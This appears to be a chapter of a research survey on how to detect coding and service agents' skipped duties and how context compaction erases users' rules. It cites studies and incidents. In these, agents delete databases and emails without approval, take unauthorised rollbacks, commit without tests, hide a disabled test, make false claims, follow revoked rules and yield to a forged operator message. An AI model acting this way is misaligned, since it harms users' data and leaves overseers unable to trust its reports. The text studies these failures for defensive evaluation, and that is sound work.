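### Kinds of omission

Most omissions by coding agents fall into five kinds.

| Kind | Coding example | Deadline | Evidence that would clear the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missing prior check | The agent discards all uncommitted changes without first checking whether the user has any | The discard command | A list of uncommitted changes, made after the last file change |
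| Missing confirmation | The agent deletes a database without asking (step 4) | The reset command | The user's agreement to that deletion |
| Missing verification | The agent commits without rerunning the tests (step 6) | The commit | A full test result from after the last edit |
| Missing disclosure | The agent switches off a failing test and doesn't mention it | The final report | A sentence in the report that names the test |
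| Stopping early | The user wants the same fix in three files, and the agent changes two and finishes | The end of the run | The fix in the third file |

Stopping early usually leaves an unfinished state change, as defined in the previous section, so comparing states can reveal it. The other four can leave the same state that a careful agent would have left. For example, an agent that discards changes without checking does no harm if there were no changes to discard.

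### Correct results reached by breaking procedure

Cao, Driouich and Thomas (2026), in *Beyond Task Completion*, call a run a "corrupt success" if it reaches the correct final state but breaks procedure on the way. Their method, procedure-aware evaluation, divides an agent's actions into reading data, changing data and communicating with the user, and compares these with each other and with the written policy. Let $U(\tau)$ be 1 if run $\tau$ succeeds by the ordinary test and 0 if it doesn't. The stricter score is

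$$U'(\tau) = U(\tau) \prod_{m=1}^{6} I_m(\tau),$$

where each $I_m$ is 1 if the run passes a check and 0 if it fails. The six checks ask whether the agent followed the policy, described the policy correctly, did what it claimed to have done, reported data accurately, respected the user's stated wishes and answered the user's questions. A single failure reduces the score to zero.

Cao and colleagues applied this to the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of the customer-service collection τ²-Bench. Three models attempted every task four times, and GPT-5 judged the runs.

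| Model | Retail: success | Retail: success with no violation | Airline: success | Airline: success with no violation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 79% | 58% | 60% | 44% |
| Kimi-K2-Thinking | 61% | 27% | 48% | 30% |
| Mistral-Large-3 | 68% | 16% | 40% | 9% |

Corrupt successes made up about 27% of GPT-5's successes in both settings, 38% to 56% of Kimi's and 76% to 78% of Mistral's. Mistral scored higher than Kimi on the ordinary retail measure but lower on the strict one. Succeeding without a violation in all four attempts is harder still. GPT-5, the best of the three, did so on only 24% of retail tasks and 18% of airline tasks.

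These figures show how much a success rate can miss, but they don't measure how often agents skip required steps. Many of the violations are false statements, such as a wrong baggage allowance or an invented cancellation rule, and the published totals for breaking policy combine missing checks with forbidden actions. A better measure of omissions is the number of reference-solution actions the agent never performed. This averaged about 0.7 per run for Kimi and between 0.2 and 0.3 for both GPT-5 and Mistral. Mistral has by far the most corrupt successes but skips no more of these actions than GPT-5, so its problem is mainly what it does and what it tells the customer.

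Cao and colleagues checked by hand all 131 successes in the airline tasks that the judge had flagged as corrupt, and confirmed about 95% of them. They didn't do the same for the successes that the judge passed, so nobody knows how many violations it missed. GPT-5 was also judging its own runs, and any leniency towards them would have made it miss violations.

Two of the airline runs show why the parts of a duty need to be defined carefully. In one, the customer agreed to a flight change with the refund going to a travel certificate. The system rejected the certificate, and the agent used a gift card instead without asking again. The benchmark expected the gift card, so the run got full marks, although the customer had only confirmed the certificate. Similarly, in the invented session, a user's agreement to clear a cache would not have covered the loss of a database.

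In the other run, the agent correctly refused to cancel a ticket and offered a new booking, which the simulated customer accepted. The agent never made the booking because the customer's acceptance message also contained the marker that ends the conversation, which left the agent no turn in which to act. Cao and colleagues attribute the missing booking to the test environment. A coding agent is in the same position if the user closes the session after the agent edits the code but before it can run the tests. A judge should record such a duty as still open when the run ended, because no deadline had passed when the agent lost its chance to fulfil it.

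### Finding duties in an agent's instructions

A judge needs a list of duties before it can look for omissions, and writing one by hand for every agent takes a lot of work. Sharma, Barke and Zorn (2026), in *Willful Disobedience*, present AgentPex, a tool that derives the list from the agent's own instructions:

1. It converts the run into a standard form that contains the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions), the descriptions of the tools and all the messages.
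2. A language model extracts rules from the prompt and tool descriptions. It may take only concrete rules that the text states, and may not add general good practice. The rules cover the agent's replies, the order of its actions, forbidden sequences of tool calls and the values it may pass to tools.
3. From the user's task, the model also predicts a plan of tool calls and the final state.
4. Further model calls check the run against the rules, the plan and the predicted state, and score each from 0 to 100.

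For an airline desk, this produced 68 rules about replies and 36 about the order of actions. Checking a run took about nine model calls and cost around two cents.

Sharma and colleagues applied AgentPex to 424 τ²-Bench runs by three older models, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4.1 and o4-mini. Of the 58 Claude runs with a perfect outcome score, 48 (83%) contained at least one violation. Nearly all of these 48 runs broke the same rule in the prompt, which forbids the agent to write to the customer and call a tool in the same message. Claude broke this rule in 128 of its 140 runs and followed it in only 12, so at least 46 of the 58 perfect runs must have broken it. Few customers would care about this violation, although it does breach the instructions.

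The omissions were rarer and more serious. In 11 instances, Claude did arithmetic in its reply without calling the required calculator tool. It also skipped verification 30 times, the most of the three models, by changing something and not checking the result. Only o4-mini changed accounts without first verifying the customer's identity, which it did in seven instances. These three faults would count equally in a tally of violations, although only the last could let a stranger into someone's account.

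The skipped verifications also raise the question of whether good practice counts as a duty. In one run, a customer who had booked seven flights asked the agent to cancel two that clashed with others. The agent cancelled the right two but didn't look the bookings up again afterwards. AgentPex flagged this because its predicted plan included the second lookup. The ban on adding good practice covers only the extracted rules, so the plan, which is a model's idea of how to do the job well, can include steps that no rule requires. The second lookup is sensible because a cancellation can fail without an error message, but that alone doesn't make it a duty.

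Small manual checks were encouraging. In the telecom tasks, people found no false alarms among 13 violations that AgentPex had flagged. Nine of ten extracted rules matched the prompt in full. The tenth omitted the condition under which it applied, which is a dangerous error when labelling omissions because the judge will treat the rule as always in force and report omissions in runs where the agent had no such duty. Sharma and colleagues haven't tested the tool on software agents, and they warn that one mistake can break rules in several sets and so lower the score more than once.

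### Why judges overlook what is missing

A judge that has the rules may still not notice that something is missing. The best evidence comes from medicine, where AI systems listen to consultations and draft the doctor's notes. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested whether model judges could find errors in a note by comparing it with the transcript. They copied accurate notes and introduced one error into each copy. In 293 copies they removed a fact, such as an allergy to an antibiotic, and in 202 they added or altered one.

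The researchers built eight judges on the same model, varying whether the judge also had to check for missing information, whether it gave a verdict or a score, and whether it was asked once or eight times. They first measured how often a judge scored the flawed note below the accurate original, counting a tie as half. Guessing would give 0.50. The judges reached 0.79 to 0.94 for additions and alterations but only 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions.

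A judge in real use has no accurate original for comparison. The second measure was therefore how often it flagged a single note.

| Method | Notes with an omission: flagged | Accurate notes: flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score, averaged over eight attempts | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| One yes-or-no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40.3% | 31.8% |
| List the facts, then check each one (several model calls) | 24.6% | 2.7% |
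| List the facts, then check each one (a single call) | 36.9% | 6.2% |

The second judge catches the most omissions, but it also flags almost a third of the accurate notes, so its flags are weak evidence of an omission. Fox and colleagues tried to improve ordinary judges with different wording, repeated votes and a program that rewrites prompts. These changes made the judges more or less likely to flag a note, but not usefully better at telling accurate notes from inaccurate ones.

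It helped to change the judge's task so that it first lists the facts established in the transcript and then looks for each one in the note. The paper's preferred explanation is that the judge can point to the text of an added fact but has nothing to point to when a fact is omitted. With a list, the judge can check specific questions, such as whether the note mentions the allergy, instead of answering the open question of whether anything is missing. In the method with several calls, the model that lists the facts never sees the note, so the note can't influence which facts it looks for.

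The improvement is substantial, but the better method still missed 63% of the flawed notes. Fox and colleagues also chose the flagging rules for the last two methods after seeing results, so those methods' rates may look somewhat better than they should. A list is also not enough by itself. A crude version with about 62 unchecked facts per consultation flagged 98.7% of accurate notes, because no real note contains everything discussed.

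The eight ordinary judges may have missed some omissions because they had no reasoning budget and a short limit on their answers, both set to reflect typical costs. Without room to reason, the prompt used in the single-call method did little better than guessing. Current models with generous budgets might do better than these figures suggest. A judge from a second model family did better at flagging single notes but, like the first family, still detected additions far more reliably than omissions.

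### From clinical notes to agent runs

None of this involved an agent's run, so the percentages don't transfer. The method would probably still work for agents, because nothing about it is specific to medicine. A list of duties would replace the list of facts, and the judge would look in the record for evidence of each duty. This fits the result from Mohammadi's refund desk, where the written procedure included the eligibility check, so the step-checking judge could look for it.

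One advantage of agent runs over clinical notes is that tool calls are exact. For rule B, a program can search the log for an edit, a full test run and a commit without using a model. Confirmation and disclosure are harder to detect because the evidence is in ordinary language.

Judging coding agents also involves a difficulty that resembles the worst case in the clinical study. Both of the better methods failed when a note had lost the main statement of a fact but mentioned it again elsewhere, because the judge found the second mention and counted the fact as present. Outdated evidence could mislead a judge in the same way. If the question is "did the agent run the full test suite?", the correct answer for the invented session is yes, at step 3. The question needs to be whether the agent ran the full suite after step 5 (the trigger) and before step 6 (the deadline). Nobody has yet measured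 how often judges of coding agents make this mistake, or how much better they do when the question includes the trigger and the deadline.

The other two studies in this section relied on model judges, and their manual checks concentrated on the cases those judges flagged. If model judges tend to overlook omissions, as the clinical result suggests, the reported numbers of skipped steps are more likely to be too low than too high.

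### What programmers complain about

*The Verification Horizon* (Qwen Team, 2026), a study of how to reward coding agents, offers a view of omissions in real programming work. The Qwen Team, which develops the Qwen models, collected 125,528 conversations between senior engineers at its company and a coding assistant. A model read each of the users' replies and recorded whether it approved of the assistant's previous work, criticised it or did neither. For each criticism, it chose one of six reasons:

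| Reason | Share of criticisms |
|---|---|
| Execution error | 56.6% |
| Misunderstanding | 21.1% |
| Omission | 8.9% |
| Overaction (doing more than the user asked) | 6.3% |
| Inefficiency | 4.9% |
| Poor communication | 2.1% |

An omission here means the assistant left out part of what the user requested. In one example, it ignored the time window the user had set for a report. In another, it built a student management page with no way to edit or delete students. A user's question such as "Did you forget to add the index?" also counts as reporting an omission, because the user evidently knows the answer.

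The 8.9% is a lower bound for two reasons. First, the model records only what users express, so it doesn't count omissions that nobody noticed, and a skipped test run is easy to miss if the code works. Second, the execution error category takes priority over omission. If the assistant skips the tests and the program then crashes, the user complains about the crash and the model records an execution error.

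For runs with no later reply from a user, *The Verification Horizon* provides a rubric with the same six categories. Each category has six to nine items, which a model judge scores from 0 (a severe risk that the user would complain) to 4 (no apparent problem). This is more informative than a single verdict on completeness because the judge has to consider specific behaviours one at a time. But the categories don't match the kinds of omission defined above. Execution error covers both failing to verify work and misleadingly claiming to have finished it, so the commit without tests and the outdated report in the invented session would lower the execution score. The omission score alone therefore doesn't measure how often an agent skips required steps.

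A judge can also skip checks. In a separate part of the work, the Qwen Team had an agent evaluate whole programs that other models built from a written specification. The agent turned the specification into a checklist, but at first it often read the code without running anything, and so passed programs that didn't work. The team then revised the instructions to require tests, including tests of the whole program. Over four versions of the instructions, the share of tasks on which the agent picked the best of up to four candidates rose from 57.9% to 67.4%. A fifth version, with more detailed rules and prohibitions, lowered it to 59.6%. Some of that drop may be chance, since there were only 104 tasks, but it is another reason to keep a list of duties short.

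### When a skipped step is a valid shortcut

These labels can penalise an agent for sensible behaviour. In one run that AgentPex flagged, the agent correctly added $248 and $259 to get $507 in its reply, without calling the calculator. Sharma and colleagues concede that this can look like a feature, because the agent saves time and the customer loses nothing. They ask how a developer should separate instructions that an agent must obey from those that are only advice. The answer depends largely on where the agent's duty comes from.

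A label based on an explicit rule should stand even when the shortcut worked. The calculator may leave a record that an auditor needs, and the agent can't assume it knows every purpose of a rule. A user who finds rule B excessive for a change to a comment can waive it, and the agent can ask for a waiver. The label records only that the agent broke the rule. A separate entry should record severity, which would be far lower for Claude's arithmetic than for o4-mini's skipped identity checks. Cao and colleagues list the lack of severity grading as a limitation of their method.

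The judge should also accept any equivalent evidence. AgentPex, for example, counts any clear expression of agreement as confirmation. For rule B, any command that runs the full suite is enough. Comparing an agent's actions with a reference solution is riskier, because the solution may leave out a legitimate alternative. If the airline agent had completed the new booking that its customer accepted, the benchmark would have failed it for changing the database, even though the policy allowed new bookings.

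If an agent has to verify only what it claims, it can still take many shortcuts by claiming less. For example, an agent that reports "The tests passed before my last edit" doesn't have to run them again. The rubric in *The Verification Horizon* follows this approach, instructing the judge not to penalise an agent heavily if the agent makes a reasonable attempt, states clearly what it did and didn't verify, and doesn't claim a complete fix.

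The objection is strongest against duties that are only habits, such as looking up a booking again after cancelling it or reading the documentation before a small edit. AgentPex gives its predicted plan the highest weight, so departing from a plan that nobody prescribed can cap the score for the whole run. A judge can note that the agent skipped a useful habit, but shouldn't label that an omission. Habits may still be worth encouraging, as the link between testing and success in Mehtiyev and Assunção's comparison suggests. A user or developer who wants every agent to follow a habit can make it an explicit rule by writing it down.

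Some duties don't fit clearly into any of these groups. The report at step 7 doesn't mention the lost database. Rule C required the agent to ask before deleting data, but it didn't require the agent to report a deletion afterwards, and the claim about the tests doesn't cover the database. On a strict reading, the agent had no duty to disclose the loss. But almost anyone who wants to be asked before a deletion would also want to be told about one that had already happened. A judge should label the silence as a missing disclosure and mark the duty as inferred from rule C, so that a reader who prefers the strict reading can disregard the label.

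## Whether a constraint survives a long session

Two public incidents resemble the loss of rule C in the invented session. In February 2026, Summer Yue, who works on AI alignment at Meta, asked an agent to suggest emails she could delete and told it not to act until she said so, but it deleted emails anyway. By her account, her inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, which removed the order to wait. In July 2025, a coding agent made by the software company Replit deleted a production database, the live copy a business relies on. Its user, the investor Jason Lemkin, had declared a code freeze, a period when nobody is supposed to change anything.

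Yue's explanation is plausible. *Lost in Context Compaction* (2026) recreated the situation with another agent, which obeyed the same order until compaction. The summary left out the order and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. When the user told the agent to continue, it deleted ten emails without approval. Compaction can cause this kind of failure, but only the summary from Yue's session could confirm that it did in that case. The cause of the Replit deletion is less clear, because the public accounts don't establish whether the freeze was still in the agent's context. Replit responded by separating development databases from production ones, which limits the damage an agent can do even if an instruction is no longer in its context.

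The agents' own explanations don't settle either case. Yue's agent told her afterwards that it remembered her instruction and had violated it. Replit's agent said that it had panicked and that nobody could restore the database, but the second claim was wrong. An agent writes such an explanation afterwards from the text in its context, which by then includes the user's complaint. If the complaint repeats the rule, the agent's claim to remember it is not evidence that the rule was in its context when it acted.

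### The life of a constraint

A constraint can pass through six stages.

| Stage | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Given | Someone with the authority to do so states the rule | The user sets rules A, B and C |
| Active | The rule governs what the agent does next | Rule A applies to every edit |
| Amended | A new version replaces the old one | The user allows changes to one file in `config/` |
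| Satisfied | The agent has done what a requirement demands | The full test run at step 3 |
| Revoked | The user withdraws the rule | The user says the full suite is unnecessary |
| Expired | The rule ends by its own terms | A code freeze reaches its last day |

A requirement can apply again after the agent has satisfied it, as rule B does after each new edit. A prohibition is never completed, so an agent that leaves `config/` alone at step 2 still may not change it at step 5. Approval can also lift a rule for one action only. If Yue had approved the deletion of ten emails, the order to wait would still have applied to the rest.

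A rule stays in force whether or not the agent can still see it, so compaction isn't one of the stages. A judge therefore has to use the user's messages, rather than the agent's summary, to work out which rules are active.

### Recalling a rule and acting on it

An agent can have a rule in its context, and even state it correctly when asked, but still break it. In the invented session, the agent broke rule C at step 4, when the rule was no longer in its context, and rule B at step 6, when the rule still was. Both steps get −1, but they need different fixes, so a label should also record whether the rule was in the agent's context at the time.

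The chance that an agent breaks a rule is the sum of these two routes:

$$P(\text{break}) = P(\text{lost})\,P(\text{break} \mid \text{lost}) + P(\text{kept})\,P(\text{break} \mid \text{kept}).$$

"Lost" means the rule is missing from the context when the agent acts. Better summaries reduce $P(\text{lost})$ but don't stop an agent from ignoring a rule that is still in its context.

### Prohibitions in long conversations

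*Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) studies rules that stay in the context. The paper calls prohibitions "omission constraints" because an agent obeys them by not doing something. But "omission" can also mean failing to do something required, which is nearly the opposite, so "prohibition" is clearer.

The April 2026 experiment covered 12 models and 4,416 trials. In each trial, an agent investigated a fault in a fictional web application. At turn 2 it read a policy file with eight formatting rules. Three were requirements, such as including the incident number in every reply, and five were prohibitions, such as never using bullet points. After 5 to 25 turns, the user asked for a detailed report on the incident, and a program checked the reply against all eight rules. The conversations reached at most about 35,000 tokens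 (word fragments that models process), far less than most of the models can take in.

Mistral Large 3 obeyed the ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5, 33% at turn 16 and 20% at turn 25. It included the incident number every time. Gamage concludes that prohibitions decay while requirements persist, and warns that an operator who monitors only the required items would see nothing wrong. That warning is sound, but the general conclusion goes further than the data. Results for individual rules exist for only four of the 12 models:

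| Model | No bullet points, turn 5 → 25 | Incident number, turn 5 → 25 | Closing tag, turn 5 → 25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large 3 | 73% → 20% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |
| Qwen 3.5 | 60% → 10% | 100% → 100% | 47% → 33% |
| Nemotron 120B | 77% → 63% | 37% → 100% | 43% → 87% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% | 100% → 100% |

Only Mistral fits the description well. Qwen often omitted the closing tag, which is a requirement, and Nemotron followed its requirements poorly at first and then improved. The models also kept following most of the prohibitions. Mistral used more code blocks as the conversation went on, but Qwen and Nemotron followed the four prohibitions other than the one on bullet points at least 90% of the time at every depth. Much of the evidence therefore comes from the bullet-point rule, which is partly a requirement because the policy file worded it as "Use numbered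 lists only; never bullet points".

Requirements also have the advantage that an agent can copy its own earlier compliance, such as including the incident number in each reply. Avoiding bullet points leaves nothing to copy, and a single lapse leaves an example of the wrong behaviour. Gamage acknowledges that the design can't separate this effect from a real difference in how models treat prohibitions and requirements. Nobody has tested whether a rule such as "never delete data without asking" would fade at a similar rate, and a model may treat it more seriously than a rule about punctuation.

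### What compaction does to the rules

Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, describe the usual form of compaction, as the open-source coding agent OpenCode carries it out:

1. After each turn, the software compares the length of the context with a limit. Most agents set the limit at 90% to 95% of what the model can take in.
2. At the limit, the software asks the model for a summary of what it has done, what it is working on, which files it is changing and what comes next. The request also mentions constraints "that should persist".
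3. The software discards the old context. The new one contains the system prompt, the summary and an instruction to continue.
4. When the new context fills up, the model writes another summary, this time from the earlier summary and whatever has happened since.

After the fourth step, a rule that an earlier summary dropped can return only if the user repeats it or the agent finds it in a file. Rules in the system prompt are safer. Chen (2026), in *Governance Decay*, gave three models the same rules in different places and then compacted the context. Violations didn't increase for rules in the system prompt, but they rose by 50 percentage points for rules in a user's message, 45 for rules in the agent's stored memory and 33 for rules in a tool result.

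Chen's main experiment used nine tasks and seven models. Each agent received a rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and then did a long stretch of harmless work. The user then made a request that the agent could fulfil only by breaking the rule. With the full history in context, no agent broke it. After one compaction of that history, 30% did, and the rate ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. When nobody had stated a rule, 47% of agents took the action that the rule would have forbidden.

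The increase was 50 points for company policies, such as a spending limit, and only 6 points for rules that models tend to follow without being told, such as not disclosing a customer's social security number. The rules most at risk are therefore the ones a model can't guess. Rule A is an example, since an agent has no way to infer from a folder called `config/` that it must leave the folder alone.

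To check that the missing rule was responsible, Chen compared summaries that had kept the rule with summaries that had dropped it, including some from runs where planted text tried to push the rule out. None of the 90 agents whose summary kept the rule broke it, compared with 38% of the 315 whose summary had dropped it. In the formula above, this gives

$$0.78 \times 0.38 + 0.22 \times 0 \approx 0.30.$$

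Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it. The table shows how often the acting model broke the rule, with 15 runs in each cell.

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM looked safe in the main experiment because its summaries keep the rule. When it worked from DeepSeek's summary, it broke the rule in about half of its runs. The acting model matters too, although Chen infers that only the summariser drives the failure. In the first row, where the same model wrote the summaries for both, Claude broke the rule about a third as often as DeepSeek.

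Ying, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *The Missing Boundary*, removed the rules themselves, so the result doesn't depend on what a summariser happens to drop. Five models worked on ordinary business tasks in a simulated environment. In one task, the agent had to prepare to restore an earlier version of a live system and then wait for the release owner's approval. A safe way to finish was always available, but the agent also had a tool that would restore the old version immediately. The researchers compared three kinds of context on four such tasks, with 100 runs for each kind:

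| Context | Runs with an unauthorised action |
|---|---|
| Full history | 0% |
| Summary that keeps the rules | 0% |
| Summary that leaves the rules out | 87% |

The middle row matters most, because it shows that shortening the context did no harm here as long as the rules survived. The 87% measures $P(\text{break} \mid \text{lost})$ on four tasks that Ying and colleagues chose because they had produced many violations before. It doesn't measure how often real compaction drops a rule. An agent that has lost the approval rule doesn't know it is breaking one, so the figure also shows how seldom these models stop to ask unless told to.

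The agents also sometimes broke rules they still had. In an earlier experiment on six other tasks, they had their rules and a tool they could use to break them, and they took an unauthorised action in 28 of 300 runs (9.33%).

### How often summaries lose rules

Zerhoudi, Mitrović and Granitzer (2026), in *The Compaction Cliff in Long-Running AI Agent Memory*, measured only whether rules remained in the text. They took 20 real configuration files, in which developers give standing instructions to their agents, and asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 to compress them to half their length. The prompt told the model to keep every safety rule word for word. 53% of the safety rules remained after one round of compression, and 10% after five.

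The test itself may have caused part of this loss. Each round had to halve the text, leaving less and less room for the rules. The researchers also cut any summary that exceeded its budget before scoring it, so a rule near the end of an overlong summary counted as lost. Their discussion of limitations gives a lower range for the loss in one round, 19% to 42% across four model families, and doesn't explain the difference. Either figure is still large, given that the prompt asked for the rules by name.

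Other studies found very different rates:

| Study | What the summary had to keep | Share kept after one compaction |
|---|---|---|
| Chen | One rule, in a very short summary, often with planted text working against it | 22% |
| *Lost in Context Compaction* | Users' limits on how to do a task, on one of its test sets | At most 28.6% |
| Zerhoudi and colleagues | Safety rules in configuration files, at half the length | 53% |
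| Salle and colleagues | Three rules against cheating on a programming task | 69% |
| Salle and colleagues | 269 instructions from 44 real coding sessions | 81% |

The length allowed for summaries explains some of the spread. When Chen tightened the limit from 300 words to 15, the share of summaries that kept the rule fell from 88% to 23%. The real sessions are the best guide to ordinary use, and they have the highest figure, though a second judge model put it nearer 75%. Even a good rate is inadequate when a session is compacted repeatedly. If each compaction independently kept a rule with probability 0.81, the rule would survive five compactions with probability $0.81^5 \approx 0.35$.

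Averages also hide which kinds of instructions disappear. In the real sessions, summaries lost 6.2% of instructions about what to build, but 35.9% of those about how to work (such as rule B) and 36.8% of those about what to leave alone (such as rule A). Salle and colleagues suggest that a model writing a summary keeps what it needs to continue, and that it can continue without these rules, though not correctly.

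### Why benchmarks barely register the loss

In the same study, published in October 2026, Salle and colleagues tested whether compaction harms performance. They gave agents three kinds of long task: reproducing research papers, rebuilding programs from scratch and training small language models. They varied the context length at which compaction began from 160,000 to 380,000 tokens. GPT-5.4 compacted its context about 15 times per run at the lowest setting and about twice at the highest, yet its scores hardly changed, and neither did those of Claude Opus 4.6. But the older GPT-5.3-Codex's score on research papers fell from about 0.60 to 0.38 when compaction began early.

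The program-rebuilding task forbade the agent to copy the original program, use the internet or submit anything that wasn't its own work. The first summary omitted an average of 0.92 of these three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.93. Summaries by GPT-5.3-Codex typically omitted 2.73 of the rules, compared with 0.51 for Claude Opus 4.6. Claude compacted less often, so the later summaries came mostly from the GPT models, which may exaggerate the increase over time.

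Benchmarks miss the loss of a constraint because they measure the finished product. Each task has a fixed goal, no user adds instructions along the way, and the agent's work stays on disk, so the agent can reread it after compaction. From a half-finished program, the agent can tell what it was building but not that the internet was off limits. In the invented session, the agent could recover the state of the parser from its files, but rule C existed only in the user's message.

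The agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first compaction, so the runs don't show that losing the rules led to cheating. Salle and colleagues point out that cheating may instead lead agents to drop the rules, since an agent that is already breaking a rule has little reason to restate it in a summary.

### Diluted attention or deletion

Gamage attributes the failures to diluted attention, meaning that the rule is still in the context but the model gives it less weight as other text accumulates. Chen attributes them to deletion. These explanations concern different terms of the formula, $P(\text{break} \mid \text{kept})$ and $P(\text{lost})$ respectively, so both can be true of one session. A rule might lose influence as the context grows and then disappear when the software compacts the context.

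The evidence that deleting the rules causes violations is stronger. Ying and colleagues eliminated violations by restoring the rules while leaving the task and tools the same. Chen ran a similar test on GLM-5.1, which broke the rule in 60% of runs when a summary omitted it and in none when the same summary included it. GLM-5.1 also obeyed the rule in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. That is a short conversation for a working agent, and Gamage's trials ran to about six times that length, so the result does not justify Chen's conclusion that length is not a cause.

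The evidence for dilution is mostly indirect. Bullet points became more common even in conversations where nobody had deleted the rule, so something other than deletion caused the increase. Gamage also found that failures increased with the amount of text, and that the number of turns had no further effect after accounting for text length. But outside researchers can't see how commercial models distribute attention, and copying from earlier replies would produce the same pattern. One result also counts against the simple theory that length alone weakens the rules. Adding descriptions of 20 cloud-computing tools made two models break more rules, while adding neutral text of at least the same length had a much smaller effect or none.

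An experiment could separate the explanations by varying three things independently for the same model, rule and final request:

- **Whether the rule is present.** If deletion is the whole cause, only this will matter.
- **How much other text there is.** If attention is diluted, violations will increase with length even when the rule is present, and restating the rule just before the request will reduce them.
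- **What the agent's earlier replies look like.** If copying is the cause, replacing those replies with ones that follow every rule will prevent the decline at any length.

Test sessions would have to reach hundreds of thousands of tokens to resemble real coding sessions. A single incident is simpler to test, because an investigator can check whether the rule was in the exact context the model received before the harmful action. This check requires a record of that context, so agent software should save every summary it creates.

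### Rules that change

So far, each rule has stayed the same from beginning to end. Varshney and Yadav (2026), in *StateWise*, studied conversations in which users add, change and withdraw rules. They describe the situation after turn $t$ by two sets,

$$S_t = (A_t, R_t),$$

where $A_t$ contains the active rules and $R_t$ contains those that the user has revoked or replaced. If a user asks for at most 100 words and later says 80, the 80-word limit is in $A_t$ and the 100-word limit moves to $R_t$. An agent can now fail in two ways. It can neglect a rule in $A_t$, or it can go on following a rule in $R_t$, which the paper calls relapse.

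The main tests measured how well a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, followed formatting rules that a program can check. Across 240 conversations, the share of active rules it followed fell from 0.887 at the first turn to 0.653 at the eighth. These conversations were short, so deletion can't explain the decline. Dilution is only one possible cause, because later turns also came after more changes to the rules.

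Having the model write out the current rules before each reply lowered the share of active rules followed from 0.79 to 0.59 and raised relapse from 11% to 16%. The written list matched the true one in only 0.3% of cases. The model left rules out, confused one kind with another, invented rules from the content of the task and always left the list of revoked rules empty.

Varshney and Yadav then trained the model to keep the list, first on correct lists and replies that obeyed them, then on its own successful attempts. Its lists were then right 92% of the time for kinds of rule it had seen in training, but it followed revoked rules more than twice as often as before. It could record that a user had withdrawn a rule and then obey the rule anyway. In a last round of training, they used pairs of replies to the same message to teach it to prefer the correct reply over one that followed a revoked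 rule.

| Stage of training | Revoked rules still followed, familiar kinds only | Revoked rules still followed, some unfamiliar kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 11.0% | 13.0% |
| After learning to keep the list | 25.8% | 24.6% |
| After learning from pairs | 4.2% | 9.4% |

This is the clearest evidence that recalling a rule's status and acting on it are separate skills. The practical gain was smaller. Even after the last round, the model completed only 37% of the conversations with unfamiliar rules without a mistake, and its scores fell on some other instruction-following tests. A large current model may also handle a written list much better than an 8-billion-parameter one.

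Relapse does little harm when the revoked rule concerns capital letters, but it is worrying when the rule is a permission and the agent has a shell. If a user lets the agent delete old log files and later withdraws that permission, an agent that relapses will keep deleting them. Nobody has yet run the corresponding experiment with permissions and real tools.

### Repeating, pinning and checking rules

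The simplest remedy is to repeat the rules from time to time. Gamage states in the abstract that this restores compliance, but none of the experiment's conditions tested it. Repetition takes little effort and would probably help against dilution or copying, but the suggested interval is too long. It is the number of turns after which a model obeys a rule only half the time, about 10 for Mistral, so an operator who waited that long would already have seen many violations. Developers can also train models to remember instructions better, as OpenAI has done, which a later section covers.

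Pinning is the best-tested remedy for deletion. The software stores the exact wording of each rule separately and puts it back into the context after every compaction. In Chen's main experiment, pinning reduced violations from 30% to 0% across all seven models and added about 47 tokens to the context. It still worked when the relevant rule was one of 16. It also didn't make agents overcautious. They completed 99% of permitted requests with a pinned rule, compared with 90% when the rule was in the full history.

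Pinning is less effective when someone falsely claims the authority to cancel a rule. Chen faked an operator message to announce that a new policy replaced the pinned ones, and violations rose to 17%. Telling the model that nothing in the conversation could override a pinned rule reduced violations only to 10%. The model receives the rule and the false cancellation as text in the same context and cannot reliably tell which has real authority.

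Before the software can pin a rule, something has to recognise it as a rule. Chen knew in advance which sentences to protect. Zerhoudi and colleagues had a classifier sort every line of an agent's instructions, then kept the safety rules unchanged and compressed the rest. By their measure, this preserved all the safety rules at half the length and 96% over five rounds, but those figures leave out any rule the classifier missed.

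Classifiers have particular trouble with constraints stated as facts. "The patient is allergic to penicillin" contains no "never" or "must", and a language model given an ordinary prompt recognised such statements as constraints only 62% of the time. This rose to 90% when the prompt asked instead whether some action would become unsafe if the agent didn't know the statement. A coding agent might be told that "the staging server shares its database with production", which forbids nothing but makes some commands dangerous.

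Keeping the rules also improved behaviour in most of the paper's tests, though not always by much. On airline customer-service tasks, agents succeeded 34.2% of the time with the full policy, 26.5% with the selectively compressed one and 15.4% with one cut short. The difference between the first two could be due to chance.

Software can also check each summary before the agent continues. Zerhoudi and colleagues' method looks for the core of every rule it has identified and restores the original wording if the core is missing. If the rules don't fit into the available space, it reports the result as unsafe instead of silently dropping some of them. Such a check can miss a rule that has lost an important qualification. When people reviewed a sample of rules that the paper's automatic measure had counted as preserved, they judged 28% to be weaker than the originals. For rule C, the summary "be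 careful when deleting data" still mentions deletion but omits the instruction to ask.

The software also needs to update pinned rules when the user changes them. If the user revokes rule B and the software keeps restoring it, the agent will run tests the user no longer wants. The list should contain only active rules, because reading about a revoked rule apparently makes a model more likely to follow it. When Varshney and Yadav gave the untrained model a correct list of active rules, it followed 8.4% of the revoked ones. Adding the revoked rules under a heading that told the model not to follow them raised this to 33.3%.

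Pinning all three rules would have kept rule C in the agent's context at step 4 of the invented session. The agent would have asked before running the reset command, but only if it knew the command deletes a database. Pinning wouldn't have prevented the commit at step 6, because the agent still had rule B in its context and broke it anyway. Stopping that commit reliably requires a check outside the model, such as a gate that blocks a commit until the full test suite has run.

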